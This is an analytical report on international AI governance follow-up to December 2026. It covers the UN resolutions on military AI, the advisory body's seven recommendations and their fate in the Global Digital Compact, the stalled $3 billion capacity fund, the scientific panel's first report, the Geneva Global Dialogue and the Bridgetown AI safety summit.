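The clearest follow-up took place at the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI with 159 votes in favour, far more support than any REAIM text has received. The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) presents the resolution as a result of the Call to Action and as the foundation for norms "that countries must follow", though the second claim overstates what a General Assembly resolution can do. The resolution led the Secretary-General to seek views from governments and civil society and publish a report on them in 2025. A second resolution, 80/58, called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. These tasks all fell to the UN's own staff rather than to national armed forces.

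There is little evidence of change within those armed forces. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024, which the commission cites as a guide to keeping audit trails, so British practice may have shaped the international text rather than the reverse. Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has stated its intent to implement the Blueprint, with defence minister Soipan Tuya saying the country was "steadfast in her commitment" to doing so, according to ADF. A few months after Seoul, RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) warned that the Blueprint would not advance governance unless countries committed resources to it.

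It is hard to tell whether the summits led to national action such as legal reviews of weapons. The Pathways call for reviews of weapons that use AI, consistent with governments' existing legal obligations. But Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that are party to it to review new weapons. A ministry that reviews an AI-guided drone may therefore be doing what it would have done without the summits. Training raises the same problem, since armed forces train people on new equipment anyway.

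No one appears to keep a public record of how governments have carried out the three texts. Spain's foreign ministry lists who endorsed the Pathways but not what they have done since. The Secretary-General's report collects governments' views on military AI rather than their progress against the Blueprint. Secrecy would limit any tracker, because armed forces will not publish their audit trails or test results. But a researcher could check whether each of the 45 governments on Spain's list has published a military AI strategy, appointed a focal point and explained how it conducts legal reviews.

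The next summit's host would be an obvious candidate to collect this information. South Korea had already agreed to host the second summit when the first took place. The A Coruña summit ended with no sign of a fourth, although governments had called on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to build on the text.

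## The UN advisory body's seven recommendations of 2024

The commission on military AI reported a year too late for the Seoul summit. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI launched its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, only three days before world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments decided what the UN should do about AI.

By December 2026, four of the body's seven recommendations had led to a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network of training centres and a UN office. Governments had reduced two others, on technical standards and data, to calls for cooperation. The remaining one, a global fund to help poorer countries use AI, had a $3 billion target but apparently no donors, even though the UN's public tracker showed the related promise as completed.

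### What the advisory body proposed

The body's members were particularly concerned about who takes part in governing AI. In their report, they examined seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, Guterres said he fully supported all the recommendations.

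The table compares each recommendation with the Compact and with later events. For the Compact, it relies on a United Nations presentation on the body's work, which quoted or summarised the text.

| Wording proposed | Wording in the Compact | Step taken and date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An independent international scientific panel on AI" | "A multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" | Created August 2025, members appointed February 2026 | Secure funding |
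| "A twice-yearly intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" | "A Global Dialogue on AI Governance" | Created August 2025, first session July 2026 | The second meeting each year |
| "An AI standards exchange" | A call for standards bodies to work together | Left to those bodies, September 2024 | A mandate from governments for an exchange |
| "An AI capacity development network" | Support for capacity-building, but no network in the UN's summary | Network established July 2026 | Evidence of shared computing power and data |
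| "A global fund for AI to put a floor under the AI divide" | "Innovative voluntary financing options" | Options published July 2025, target named February 2026 | A decision to create the fund, and money |
| "A global AI data framework" | A call for countries to cooperate on good data sets | Left to wider talks on data, September 2024 | Common rules on the origin and use of training data |
| "An AI office within the Secretariat" | An office to "facilitate system-wide coordination" on digital matters | In place by July 2025 | A mandate specifically for AI |

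The advisory body's recommendations were modest. It discussed an international AI agency and acknowledged that AI might one day need institutions with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, but it recommended neither. None of its recommendations would have allowed inspections of ministries or companies. This probably helps explain why governments accepted so many of them, and it makes the share accepted a poor measure of how far governments were willing to go.

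### Two texts written at the same time

Diplomats received the Compact's first full draft in April 2024, when the advisory body was between its meetings in Geneva and Singapore. The body's final report, with its seven recommendations, came later and can't have shaped that draft, but its interim report of December 2023 could have. The interim report set out principles for governing AI and the functions that international institutions might need to perform. Diplomats working on the Compact that spring would have had those functions to draw on, but not the final proposals for the bodies that would perform them.

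The Compact and the advisory body's final report show that information passed between negotiators and experts before the report's launch. In the Compact, governments refer to the body's recommendation for a "Global Fund on AI", which the body had officially published only three days earlier. Both texts also place the new dialogue on the margins of existing UN meetings. Ideas could have passed through the experts' regular briefings to member states or through the UN technology envoy's office, which served as the experts' secretariat.

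The Compact negotiations may also have influenced the experts. The experts could follow the successive drafts and see what governments would accept, and they had little reason to propose a panel in a form that negotiators had already rejected. An idea that was in the interim report before it entered a Compact draft probably came from the experts, while one that first appeared in a Compact draft and later in the final report may have come from the diplomats. This order can't be determined from the two final texts alone, so relying on their close match on the panel and the dialogue may overstate how much governments learned from the experts.

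The body's members described the report as a majority consensus and did not expect each member to endorse every point.

### The limits in resolution 79/325

In the Compact, governments approved the panel and the dialogue only in principle. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how the two would work, as Guterres noted in his speech at the dialogue's launch in September 2025. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data gives the date of adoption as 26 August 2025.

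When the negotiators got stuck, they seem to have reused wording they had already agreed on. The phrases "evidence-based" and "balanced geographic representation", both late additions to the draft, come from the Compact's paragraph on the panel. Such wording is easy to defend because every government has already accepted it, but reusing it also makes weak phrases from the earlier agreement likely to reappear.

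The advisory body had wanted the panel to publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could support development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Governments required one summary report a year and told the panel not to prescribe policy. This second limit partly matched the original proposal, which had also given the panel the job of assessing evidence. But the advisory body had wanted the panel to report on "significant gaps in the governance landscape", which would have been hard to do without implying that they should be filled. The panel has since issued short thematic briefs between its annual reports, so it still does some of the extra reporting the advisory body proposed.

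Governments cut the dialogue back more clearly. The experts had suggested two meetings a year, one mostly about opportunities and the other mostly about risks. They also wanted governments to use the dialogue to voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's ability to respond. Governments settled on one meeting a year, and Guterres did not mention incidents when he listed the dialogue's goals at its launch.

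The need for such sharing remained. By October 2026 the United States and China had made a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November Guterres again asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A deal between the two largest AI powers may well prevent more harm than a discussion among 193 states, but it gives the other 191 no right to any information.

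The dialogue has done better on the problem that most concerned the experts, which was that many countries were left out of AI discussions. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first session had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). That is close to the 118 countries the experts had counted as left out, although his test was looser than theirs.

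Funding was another limit, since both bodies rely on voluntary contributions, which governments said should be made public. An existing UN trust fund, described in the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), is seeking some of this money for the panel's work and for the travel of some delegates from developing countries. Donations from AI companies would risk creating a conflict of interest because the panel assesses their products, and publishing the contributions would reveal the conflict without removing it.

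The trust fund's managers also say that one of their projects contributed to the adoption of resolution 79/325. The project kept scientists and officials in touch between the end of the advisory body's work and the creation of the panel. That was sensible, because expert networks often lose contact once a report is finished. But governments had already committed in the Compact to creating both bodies, and the managers offer no evidence that the talks would have failed or taken longer without the project.

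American policy suggests that these limits will be hard to loosen. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Governments will have their next formal chance to change the terms at the resolution's planned review.

### An office, and two calls for cooperation

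The advisory body recommended a small AI office, reporting to the Secretary-General, to act as the "glue" between its other six proposals. In the Global Digital Compact, governments instead asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose an office for digital coordination more broadly, using the staff and money of the existing technology envoy's office. The result is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Digital Cooperation Fund's 2024 annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025), still listed the envoy's office as a partner, and the next year's report listed the new office.

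Expanding an existing office was the quickest option, and the expanded office does much of what the experts had in mind. It supports the network of training centres and led the work on financing. It has also built an online tool that guides governments through writing a national AI strategy, and launched it with Lesotho as the first user, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. But its staff must divide their time between AI, open-source software, digital identity and payment systems, and the follow-up to the rest of the Compact. Whether the recommendation counts as fulfilled depends on whether the experts mainly wanted coordination or a focus on AI.

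The standards exchange and the data framework fared worse. The experts had counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by June 2024, up from three in 2018, and complained that these bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". They wanted an exchange that would keep a register of definitions and identify gaps. They also proposed that a UN agency begin work on common standards for where AI training data comes from and how developers may use it, and on model agreements for sharing data across borders.

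In the Compact, governments asked standards organisations to work together and encouraged countries to cooperate on data sets that represent more of the world, but neither passage gives anyone a task with a deadline. The UN presentation celebrating the report's reception also says that the Compact's passages on data "need to be worked on".

The recommendations on standards and training data did badly for several reasons. Standards bodies have their own members and rules, and a company whose method becomes the standard gains an advantage over its rivals, so few of those involved wanted a UN forum to question their decisions. Rules on training data would affect copyright, privacy and trade, on which governments disagree even without AI. The experts also gave governments little to adopt quickly. They did not assign the work on data to any agency, and named the UN Commission on International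 Trade Law only as an example of one that could start it.

### The network of training centres

The UN's summary of what governments took from the report does not mention the capacity network, but the network now exists. Guterres revived the proposal in July 2025, in the closing paragraphs of the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the financing report that the Compact had requested. He invited countries to set up centres and offer them to a network that the UN would support.

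Governments responded quickly. Saudi Arabia and Kenya held an event in New York on 23 September to promote the idea, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. During the same Assembly session, India put forward IIT-Madras, one of its leading technical universities, according to Chemical Industry Digest's *IIT-Madras Selected as UN COE for AI by India*. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 included a session on the network, which Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises. The centres formally established the network in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres.

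The network started without a negotiated text because joining required so little. A government could gain international recognition by nominating a university it already funded. It did not have to pay into a common fund or let other countries decide how to spend its money.

The advisory body had imagined a network of centres that would give researchers in poorer countries access to trainers, computing power and data, and would offer fellowships and places to test AI systems. The more than 20 nominations do not show that any researcher has used another country's computers. Xinhua reported that participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 were still proposing shared regional pools of AI chips, which suggests that the network had not yet met the need for computing power. Because the network is made up of national centres, each host also decides whom to help. The priorities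 of China and Saudi Arabia, for example, may differ from those of the countries with the least capacity, even if both hosts are generous.

### How the fund stalled

The advisory body wanted the global fund to pay for what the network could not. The fund would collect money, computing time, training and data from governments and companies, and an independent board would distribute these to countries that could not get them any other way. The fund would also monitor its own effects. The advisory body did not say how large the fund should be, who should pay first or when it should open.

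Governments then weakened the proposal for a fund. In the Compact, they asked Guterres to take the recommendation into account in developing "innovative voluntary financing options", but they did not ask him to set up a fund. He was to submit the options to the General Assembly, which only had to consider them.

Guterres submitted his report on 2 July 2025. His staff sorted countries into five levels of AI capacity. Countries at the lowest level, tier 0, have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few specialists and usually no AI strategy. The aim was for each country to have a "minimum irreducible" capacity, made up of some skills, computing power, data and ready-made models, a national strategy, and a part in international cooperation. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. The report does not give the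 number of countries in that group, so it is hard to judge whether the sum is right.

The report also makes a serious case for a global fund. African leaders had announced a $60 billion AI fund earlier that year. Even if it reached every African country, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from any of the funds announced so far. The staff also warned that some of the announced funds had no clear source of money.

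Their own financing ideas have a similar weakness. The most original is a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion in a year would require contributions on $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one, and any company could withdraw at any time.

The staff cite as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The charge took almost two decades to raise a sum that the AI fund is meant to spend in four years at most. The staff note that their fund would rely on donations, whereas the airline charge resembled a tax, and that difference could matter a great deal.

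Bonds would not solve the problem either, because somebody would still have to promise the money to repay them. The staff describe how Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, spent money early by selling bonds to investors and repaying them from donors' later contributions. The donors had first made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. Creditors could instead forgive a poor country's debts if it invested the savings in AI, but they too would be giving up money. Other proposals, such as paying grants only when a country reaches agreed targets, concern how to spend the money once it arrives.

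After the report, the fund advanced mainly through speeches. In September 2025 Guterres said he would "soon" begin consultations on establishing it. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he set the target at $3 billion, the top of the range, and noted that this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that in July he promised to present recommendations for the fund soon. The fund was still a proposal at the Barbados summit on 23 November. Participants there urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity, but Xinhua's report of their appeal mentions no amounts.

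No government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund by early December 2026. The fund's target is almost 350 times the $8.6 million that a dozen donors had committed by March 2026 to the UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund, which pays for work on AI governance and other digital subjects. The first of those commitments had been made more than two years earlier.

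The clearest reason for the delay is that nobody had a further task with a deadline after July 2025. Governments had promised in the Compact to create the panel and the dialogue, which left diplomats with a text to finish, but for the fund they had asked only for a document, which they received. The panel was also much cheaper than the fund, so a firmer commitment in the Compact might still not have raised $3 billion.

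Donors also like to control their own programmes. At the summit where leaders adopted the Compact, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai announced a $120 million company fund for AI education and training. A company that runs its own scheme can choose the countries, use its own products and take the credit. It would give up these advantages by contributing to a UN fund, where the money would pass through a steering committee. Many governments were also cutting their spending at the time, as Guterres's staff acknowledged. American hostility to global governance may have put off some donors, though there is no public sign that Washington blocked the fund.

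Waiting has some merit, because an empty fund would need staff and a board while helping nobody, and would add to the unfunded announcements criticized in the UN's own report. But the fund's main advocate, Guterres, leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his successor can drop the idea without breaking any promise that governments made.

### What "completed" means on the UN's tracker

The UN publicly tracks milestones for the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement that includes the Compact. Its *Objective 5.9* page covers the paragraph about financing. The page lists the digital office as the lead and has one milestone, the submission of Guterres's report by 25 September 2025. That milestone is marked "Completed".

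The status is accurate, because governments asked for a report and Guterres delivered it almost three months early. But it shows only that a document reached the General Assembly, not whether the Assembly chose any of the options, whether a fund exists, or whether any country has more computing power as a result. In the same paragraph, governments also emphasised the importance of increased investment in AI capacity, but the page has no milestone for that. A visitor who saw only the status could reasonably think the funding had been secured.

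The United Nations' *Objective 5.7* page lists more AI milestones. The table shows a sample from both pages, with the statuses for Objective 5.7 as of January 2026.

| Milestone | Objective | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the financing report | 5.9 | 25 September 2025 | Completed |
| Publish the financing report | 5.7 | 31 July 2025 | Completed |
| Launch a report on the UN's AI activities in 2024 | 5.7 | 3 July 2025 | Completed |
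| Hold UNESCO's 2025 global forum | 5.7 | 31 December 2025 | Completed |
| Launch an online platform with training tools | 5.7 | 16 December 2025 | In progress |
| Train 10,000 people in AI skills | 5.7 | 31 December 2025 | In progress |

One report appears twice, so a tally of completed milestones would count it twice. The completed items are all documents or events. The two unfinished items would have given people something to use, and both were past their deadlines, which the label "in progress" does not make clear. Six milestones are too few to prove a general pattern, and the late items may have been finished since. The ITU now hosts an online hub that sorts UN activities on AI by type, which may be the promised platform.

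Even so, the tracker is a clear improvement on the UN's earlier practice. The envoy's office stopped mentioning the AI advisory body in its second progress report on the 2020 Roadmap. A tracker makes such omissions harder because the promise stays listed with an owner and a date, and outsiders can quickly compare the date with the status. The EU's auditors had to look for much of this information in internal documents.

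The tracker's weakness is that UN offices presumably propose milestones they can complete themselves, and no outside body appears to check the results. An office can guarantee that it will send a report to New York, but not that Germany or Microsoft will give money. This is fair to the staff, who should not be blamed for other people's decisions, but it means the tracker does not show whether governments have done their part.

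Guterres's financing report contains the start of a better measure. His staff recommended that the fund publish a yearly account of how each country's ability to use AI had changed and how this had affected its development. The tracker could also include earlier steps, such as the first pledge, the first payment and the first country to leave tier 0. No government has yet volunteered to make the first pledge, and all of these entries could stay blank for years. That would be embarrassing, but more informative than the present status.

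## The UN Scientific Panel's 2026 report and the plan still to be written

The last of the nine processes is still under way. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of the two bodies that governments created in August 2025, published its first report on 1 July 2026. Governments met in Geneva the following week to discuss AI, but they have not agreed on a plan in response to the report. Their next formal chance to do so is the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Diplomats therefore still have time to avoid some of the mistakes made in the older cases.

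### The panel and its report

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

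The members completed their report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That gave them time to assess existing research but not to commission much new research, which may be why they called the report preliminary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven subjects, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights, child safety and the management of AI systems. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

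The panel also said that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that firm evidence may arrive only after the best chance to act has passed. Suppose a new model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Evaluators could spend a year working out how much it helps, and by then several companies might have released stronger models. A government that waited for firm results would have accepted the risk in the meantime, whether or not it meant to.

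Guterres presented the report as independent science "available to every government". The UN published the executive summary in all six of its official languages, but its page for the report offers the full text only in English and French. An official who reads only Chinese can therefore read the conclusions but not most of the evidence for them.

There are also reasons to question the panel's independence. Governments had the final say over who joined, although they do not review or approve what the members write. The panel relies on voluntary contributions, which could create a conflict of interest if AI companies donate. Bengio's two roles are also a problem, because a government that distrusts one of his reports will probably distrust the other. The American objection concerned the UN's authority over AI, so better rules on conflicts of interest would not have answered it.

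### Findings without recommendations

The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, and its co-chairs had good reason to fear that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a finding that safeguards are falling behind. But many would reject a proposal to license the most advanced models, and some might then attack the finding too.

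Because the Panel's 2026 report makes no recommendations, readers cannot compare them with the text governments agree on, as they could with the UN advisory body's 2024 report. If governments agree in 2027 only to hold more workshops, they will not have rejected any advice from the Panel.

The panel's silence is more awkward because it found that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. Governments that do so will need help deciding which early steps are worth taking, which is close to the advice the panel avoids giving.

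Experts can say what a measure would probably achieve without saying that governments should adopt it. The panel could report, for instance, how often outside testers find dangerous abilities that a company's own staff missed, what such testing costs, and which countries have people who can do it. It could also compare compulsory and voluntary testing and leave the choice to governments. This seems compatible with the panel's mandate, and it would give readers a basis for judging a later plan.

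Even without such comparisons, an outsider could check whether the governments' text contains a measure that deals with each of the panel's main findings. This test is looser than checking recommendations, since people will disagree about what counts as dealing with a finding, but it would at least show if the text ignored the central warning.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel presented its findings on 6 July, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, five days after delegations received the report. By then most ministers' speeches were presumably written, so ministers could add a quotation from the report, but it was unlikely to change a government's position. The International AI Safety Report reached the Seoul and Paris summits similarly late.

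The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent months consulting governments and other groups. They received 1,532 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. An announcer at the opening ceremony seems to have put the number at 1,600, though the UN's *Setting the Scene* transcript is garbled at that point.

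Tanner and colleagues noted that governments put capacity first while most other groups put safety first. The split is understandable. A ministry with few AI specialists and unreliable electricity has more immediate problems than the behaviour of a model its citizens can barely use, while researchers and campaigners are freer to think about what may go wrong in a few years. But only governments will negotiate the next text, so the groups that put safety first will have no vote on it.

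Accounts of the attendance differ too. CADE, drawing on the co-chairs' summary, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page for the 2027 meeting also gives 163 countries. But FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Geneva office of a German political foundation, reports around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. The larger figures may include people who registered but did not come, or visitors to other technology events in Geneva that week. The co-chairs' count is the better one to use because their secretariat ran the registration.

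On either count, more than four fifths of the UN's members took part. Guterres's claim that 111 of these countries had never before joined any discussion on AI is hard to reconcile with the 2021 negotiations on UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. Delegates from 102 countries took part in those, which leaves only about 90 countries that could have been new to such discussions. He probably meant meetings outside the UN, such as the G7 and the AI summits. His basic point still holds, because the Dialogue included many countries that those meetings leave out.

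In a Center on International Cooperation paper that January, Camelli and de Mooij had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The programme in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcript sets aside 90 minutes for statements by heads of delegation and others, then 90 minutes for governments and other groups to reflect on the way forward. At three minutes each, 30 delegations could speak in the first session. All 163 would have needed more than eight hours. The organisers sensibly broke up the speeches with discussions on four themes, but two days is very little time for this many governments to do more than state their positions.

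### What the co-chairs heard

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

- AI has great promise for development, along with wide-ranging implications, and countries need to build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
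- People must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for countries to cooperate.

Some of this agreement predates the Dialogue. The co-chairs describe AI's implications as "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical". The same six words appear in the same order in resolution 79/325, which governments had adopted the previous August, and the UN repeated them in the title of one of the four themes.

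The more serious gap is on safety. None of the four convergences mentions safeguards, testing or the control of advanced models, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was another of the four themes and the panel had just warned that safeguards were falling behind. The closest is a phrase in the first convergence about weighing AI's opportunities against its risks. Capacity, by contrast, appears in two of the four. The co-chairs' list follows the governments' order of priorities much more closely than it follows the other groups' order or the emphasis of the panel's warning.

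Governments may still have accepted the panel's finding and differed over what to do. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation quotes the co-chairs as recording that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, meaning that governments have not agreed what to cover, what to do first or which bodies should do it. The article also says that keeping every member state on board before Geneva took careful political judgement. Having managed that, the co-chairs had little reason to declare a consensus on safety that one large government might then publicly deny.

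Even the listed convergences may not hold in a negotiation. The third is about human rights, but EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77 and China had not mentioned human rights in their statement at the meeting. Co-chairs can fairly report that many speakers raised the subject and nobody objected. But a negotiated text would need the group's active consent, and the group might ask for something in return, such as a firmer funding commitment.

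Protecting children looks like the safest of the four to build on. It stood out among the recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), and G7 leaders had made a declaration on child safety online three weeks before Geneva. A promise on this could also be specific. For example, governments could agree to criminalize the use of AI to produce sexual images of children by a set date. Anyone could then check the countries' laws and count how many had done it.

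### The text due in 2027

On 16 October 2026, the General Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the new co-chairs. Their job is harder than that of the first co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, who could write down what they had heard. Williams and Cha must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and the result will feed into the Compact's review.

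| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2026 | Consultations on "common understandings" | Co-chairs and governments |
| Before May 2027 | The panel's next annual report | The panel |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York | Governments and other groups |
| September 2027 | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact | Governments |
| Assembly session opening in September 2027 | Review of the panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference | Governments |

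The "common understanding" could be a negotiated declaration with several specific promises, or a page listing subjects that governments consider important. Either would arguably meet the mandate. Because the phrase refers only to priority areas, the easy outcome is a list close to the four convergences of 2026, with "capacity-building" and "human rights" as headings and no one responsible for either.

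The new co-chairs also have less time. Their predecessors had about ten months between the Dialogue's launch and the Geneva meeting, while Williams and Cha have six and a half between their appointment and the New York meeting. Talks can continue after the meeting, since the review is four months later, but diplomats needed seven months of consultations and drafts just to settle how the panel and the Dialogue would work. If the co-chairs wait until after the Dialogue to write a draft, they will have one summer to negotiate it. That suggests they should circulate a draft before May and use the Dialogue to debate it.

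Joris de Mooij, who wrote both of the center's articles, wants the co-chairs to use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" when they design the consultations and the second Dialogue. The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, but a presentation alone does little. He argues that the panel and the Dialogue are most valuable when used together. In the January paper, he and Camelli proposed using the months between the two meetings to deepen the discussion, consolidate what governments agree on and prepare more structured material for New York.

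Timing is the simplest part to get right. If the panel again publishes five days before the Dialogue, its next report will appear on 28 April 2027, when the co-chairs should already have most of a draft. The panel can time its shorter thematic briefs more freely. It released one on building capacity on 22 November 2026, and Guterres cited it in a speech at a summit in Barbados the next day, but one day was too short for anyone to negotiate over its contents. A brief in January or February on whatever subject governments find hardest would be far more useful to the people drafting the common understandings.

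That brief also suggests a way around the split between capacity and safety. As allAfrica reports, it highlights the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, because models perform far worse and can be less safe in many of them, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A country that trains people to run such tests builds capacity and improves safety with the same money. Governments that put capacity first could support this without changing their priorities, and the results would give the panel new evidence. Success would be fairly easy to measure, for example by the number of languages with published test results.

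The co-chairs could also publish a short table with their draft, listing the panel's main findings and the paragraph, if any, that responds to each. Some governments would object because empty cells would be embarrassing. But the table would stay within the limits on the panel, since it would not recommend anything, and it would show any omissions before governments adopt the text.

### Should the UN write anything new?

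Some of those involved have much larger ambitions. In an ITU press release on the eve of the Geneva meeting, Tammsaar hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments signed the UN Charter. In Geneva, Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

Others think the UN should mostly help existing bodies work together. The co-chairs' fourth convergence is closer to this view. It refers to greater "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" and gives the UN the modest role of a platform for convening countries. Two weeks after the summary, Finlay (2026) wrote in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks "is already in our hands". If so, governments should focus on carrying it out.

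There are good reasons to coordinate existing work instead of writing a new framework. The G7 has its Hiroshima Process, the OECD has staff who have worked on AI for years, and the summits have produced a network of institutes that test models. A new framework would take years to negotiate and would probably repeat much of this work. A coordinating role might also attract less opposition from the US government, which has said that international talks must not drift towards global governance.

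Most countries do not belong to the bodies the UN would be coordinating. The advisory body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven leading initiatives. If the UN only helps these groups align their work, it will be passing on rules that most UN members had no part in writing. Coordination also cannot fill gaps that all the existing bodies share, such as the lack of the thresholds for severe risk that ministers promised at Seoul.

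The choice may be less stark in practice. The UN could publish a single list of the promises that governments and companies have made in other forums, and ask countries outside those forums which promises they want to join. UN officials already keep a tracker of the UN's own milestones. The list would require no new principles, and it would show where nobody has promised anything. Governments could then decide whether those gaps need a new agreement.

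### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Guterres went ahead without waiting for the co-chairs. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week of speeches that September, compared with three in 2017.

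At the close, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying them. This proposal addresses the panel's warning far more directly than the co-chairs' four convergences did. It does not include red lines, one of his four priorities in July, though he repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

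The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The table lists the main requests made in Bridgetown, most of them taken from Xinhua's reporting. Some came from Guterres and the participants and may not be in the Call itself.

| Request | Who made it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Begin talks on a risk management framework | Guterres | Yes, a resolution or a first meeting would show it |
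| Develop the framework within a year | Guterres | Partly, as the date is clear but not what would count as a framework |
| Invest more in AI capacity in developing countries | The Call to Action | Hardly, without a sum or a starting figure |
| Give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips | Participants | Partly, as a pool either exists or doesn't, but nobody has defined "basic" |
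| Support an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control | Participants | Partly, by counting the governments that endorse it |
| Be more open about serious incidents and near misses | Guterres | Not yet, because countries have no agreed place to report them |

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, passed on the request about human control. The request probably refers to the September appeal by leaders of more than twenty countries. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* summarises an account in which Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. Counting endorsements would show how widely governments support human control, but not whether anyone controls a model better than before.

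The one-year deadline is the boldest request and the least likely to be met. It falls on 23 November 2027, a year after Bridgetown and two months after the Compact's review, so governments could in theory use the co-chairs' consultations and the review to produce a framework in time. But they took eleven months to set up a panel and an annual meeting, neither of which has authority over companies or ministries, and independent oversight of advanced models would be far more contentious. Nobody is responsible for drafting the framework. Unless the General Assembly adds that task to the co-chairs' mandate or starts a separate negotiation early in 2027, the deadline will probably pass without a zero draft.

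Guterres also leaves office five weeks after making the request. This frees him to ask for more than governments like, but he can't spend the following year pressing them. His successor can drop the idea, as well as Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity.

Mottley and French President Emmanuel Macron suggested ways to make progress without a global agreement. Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market.

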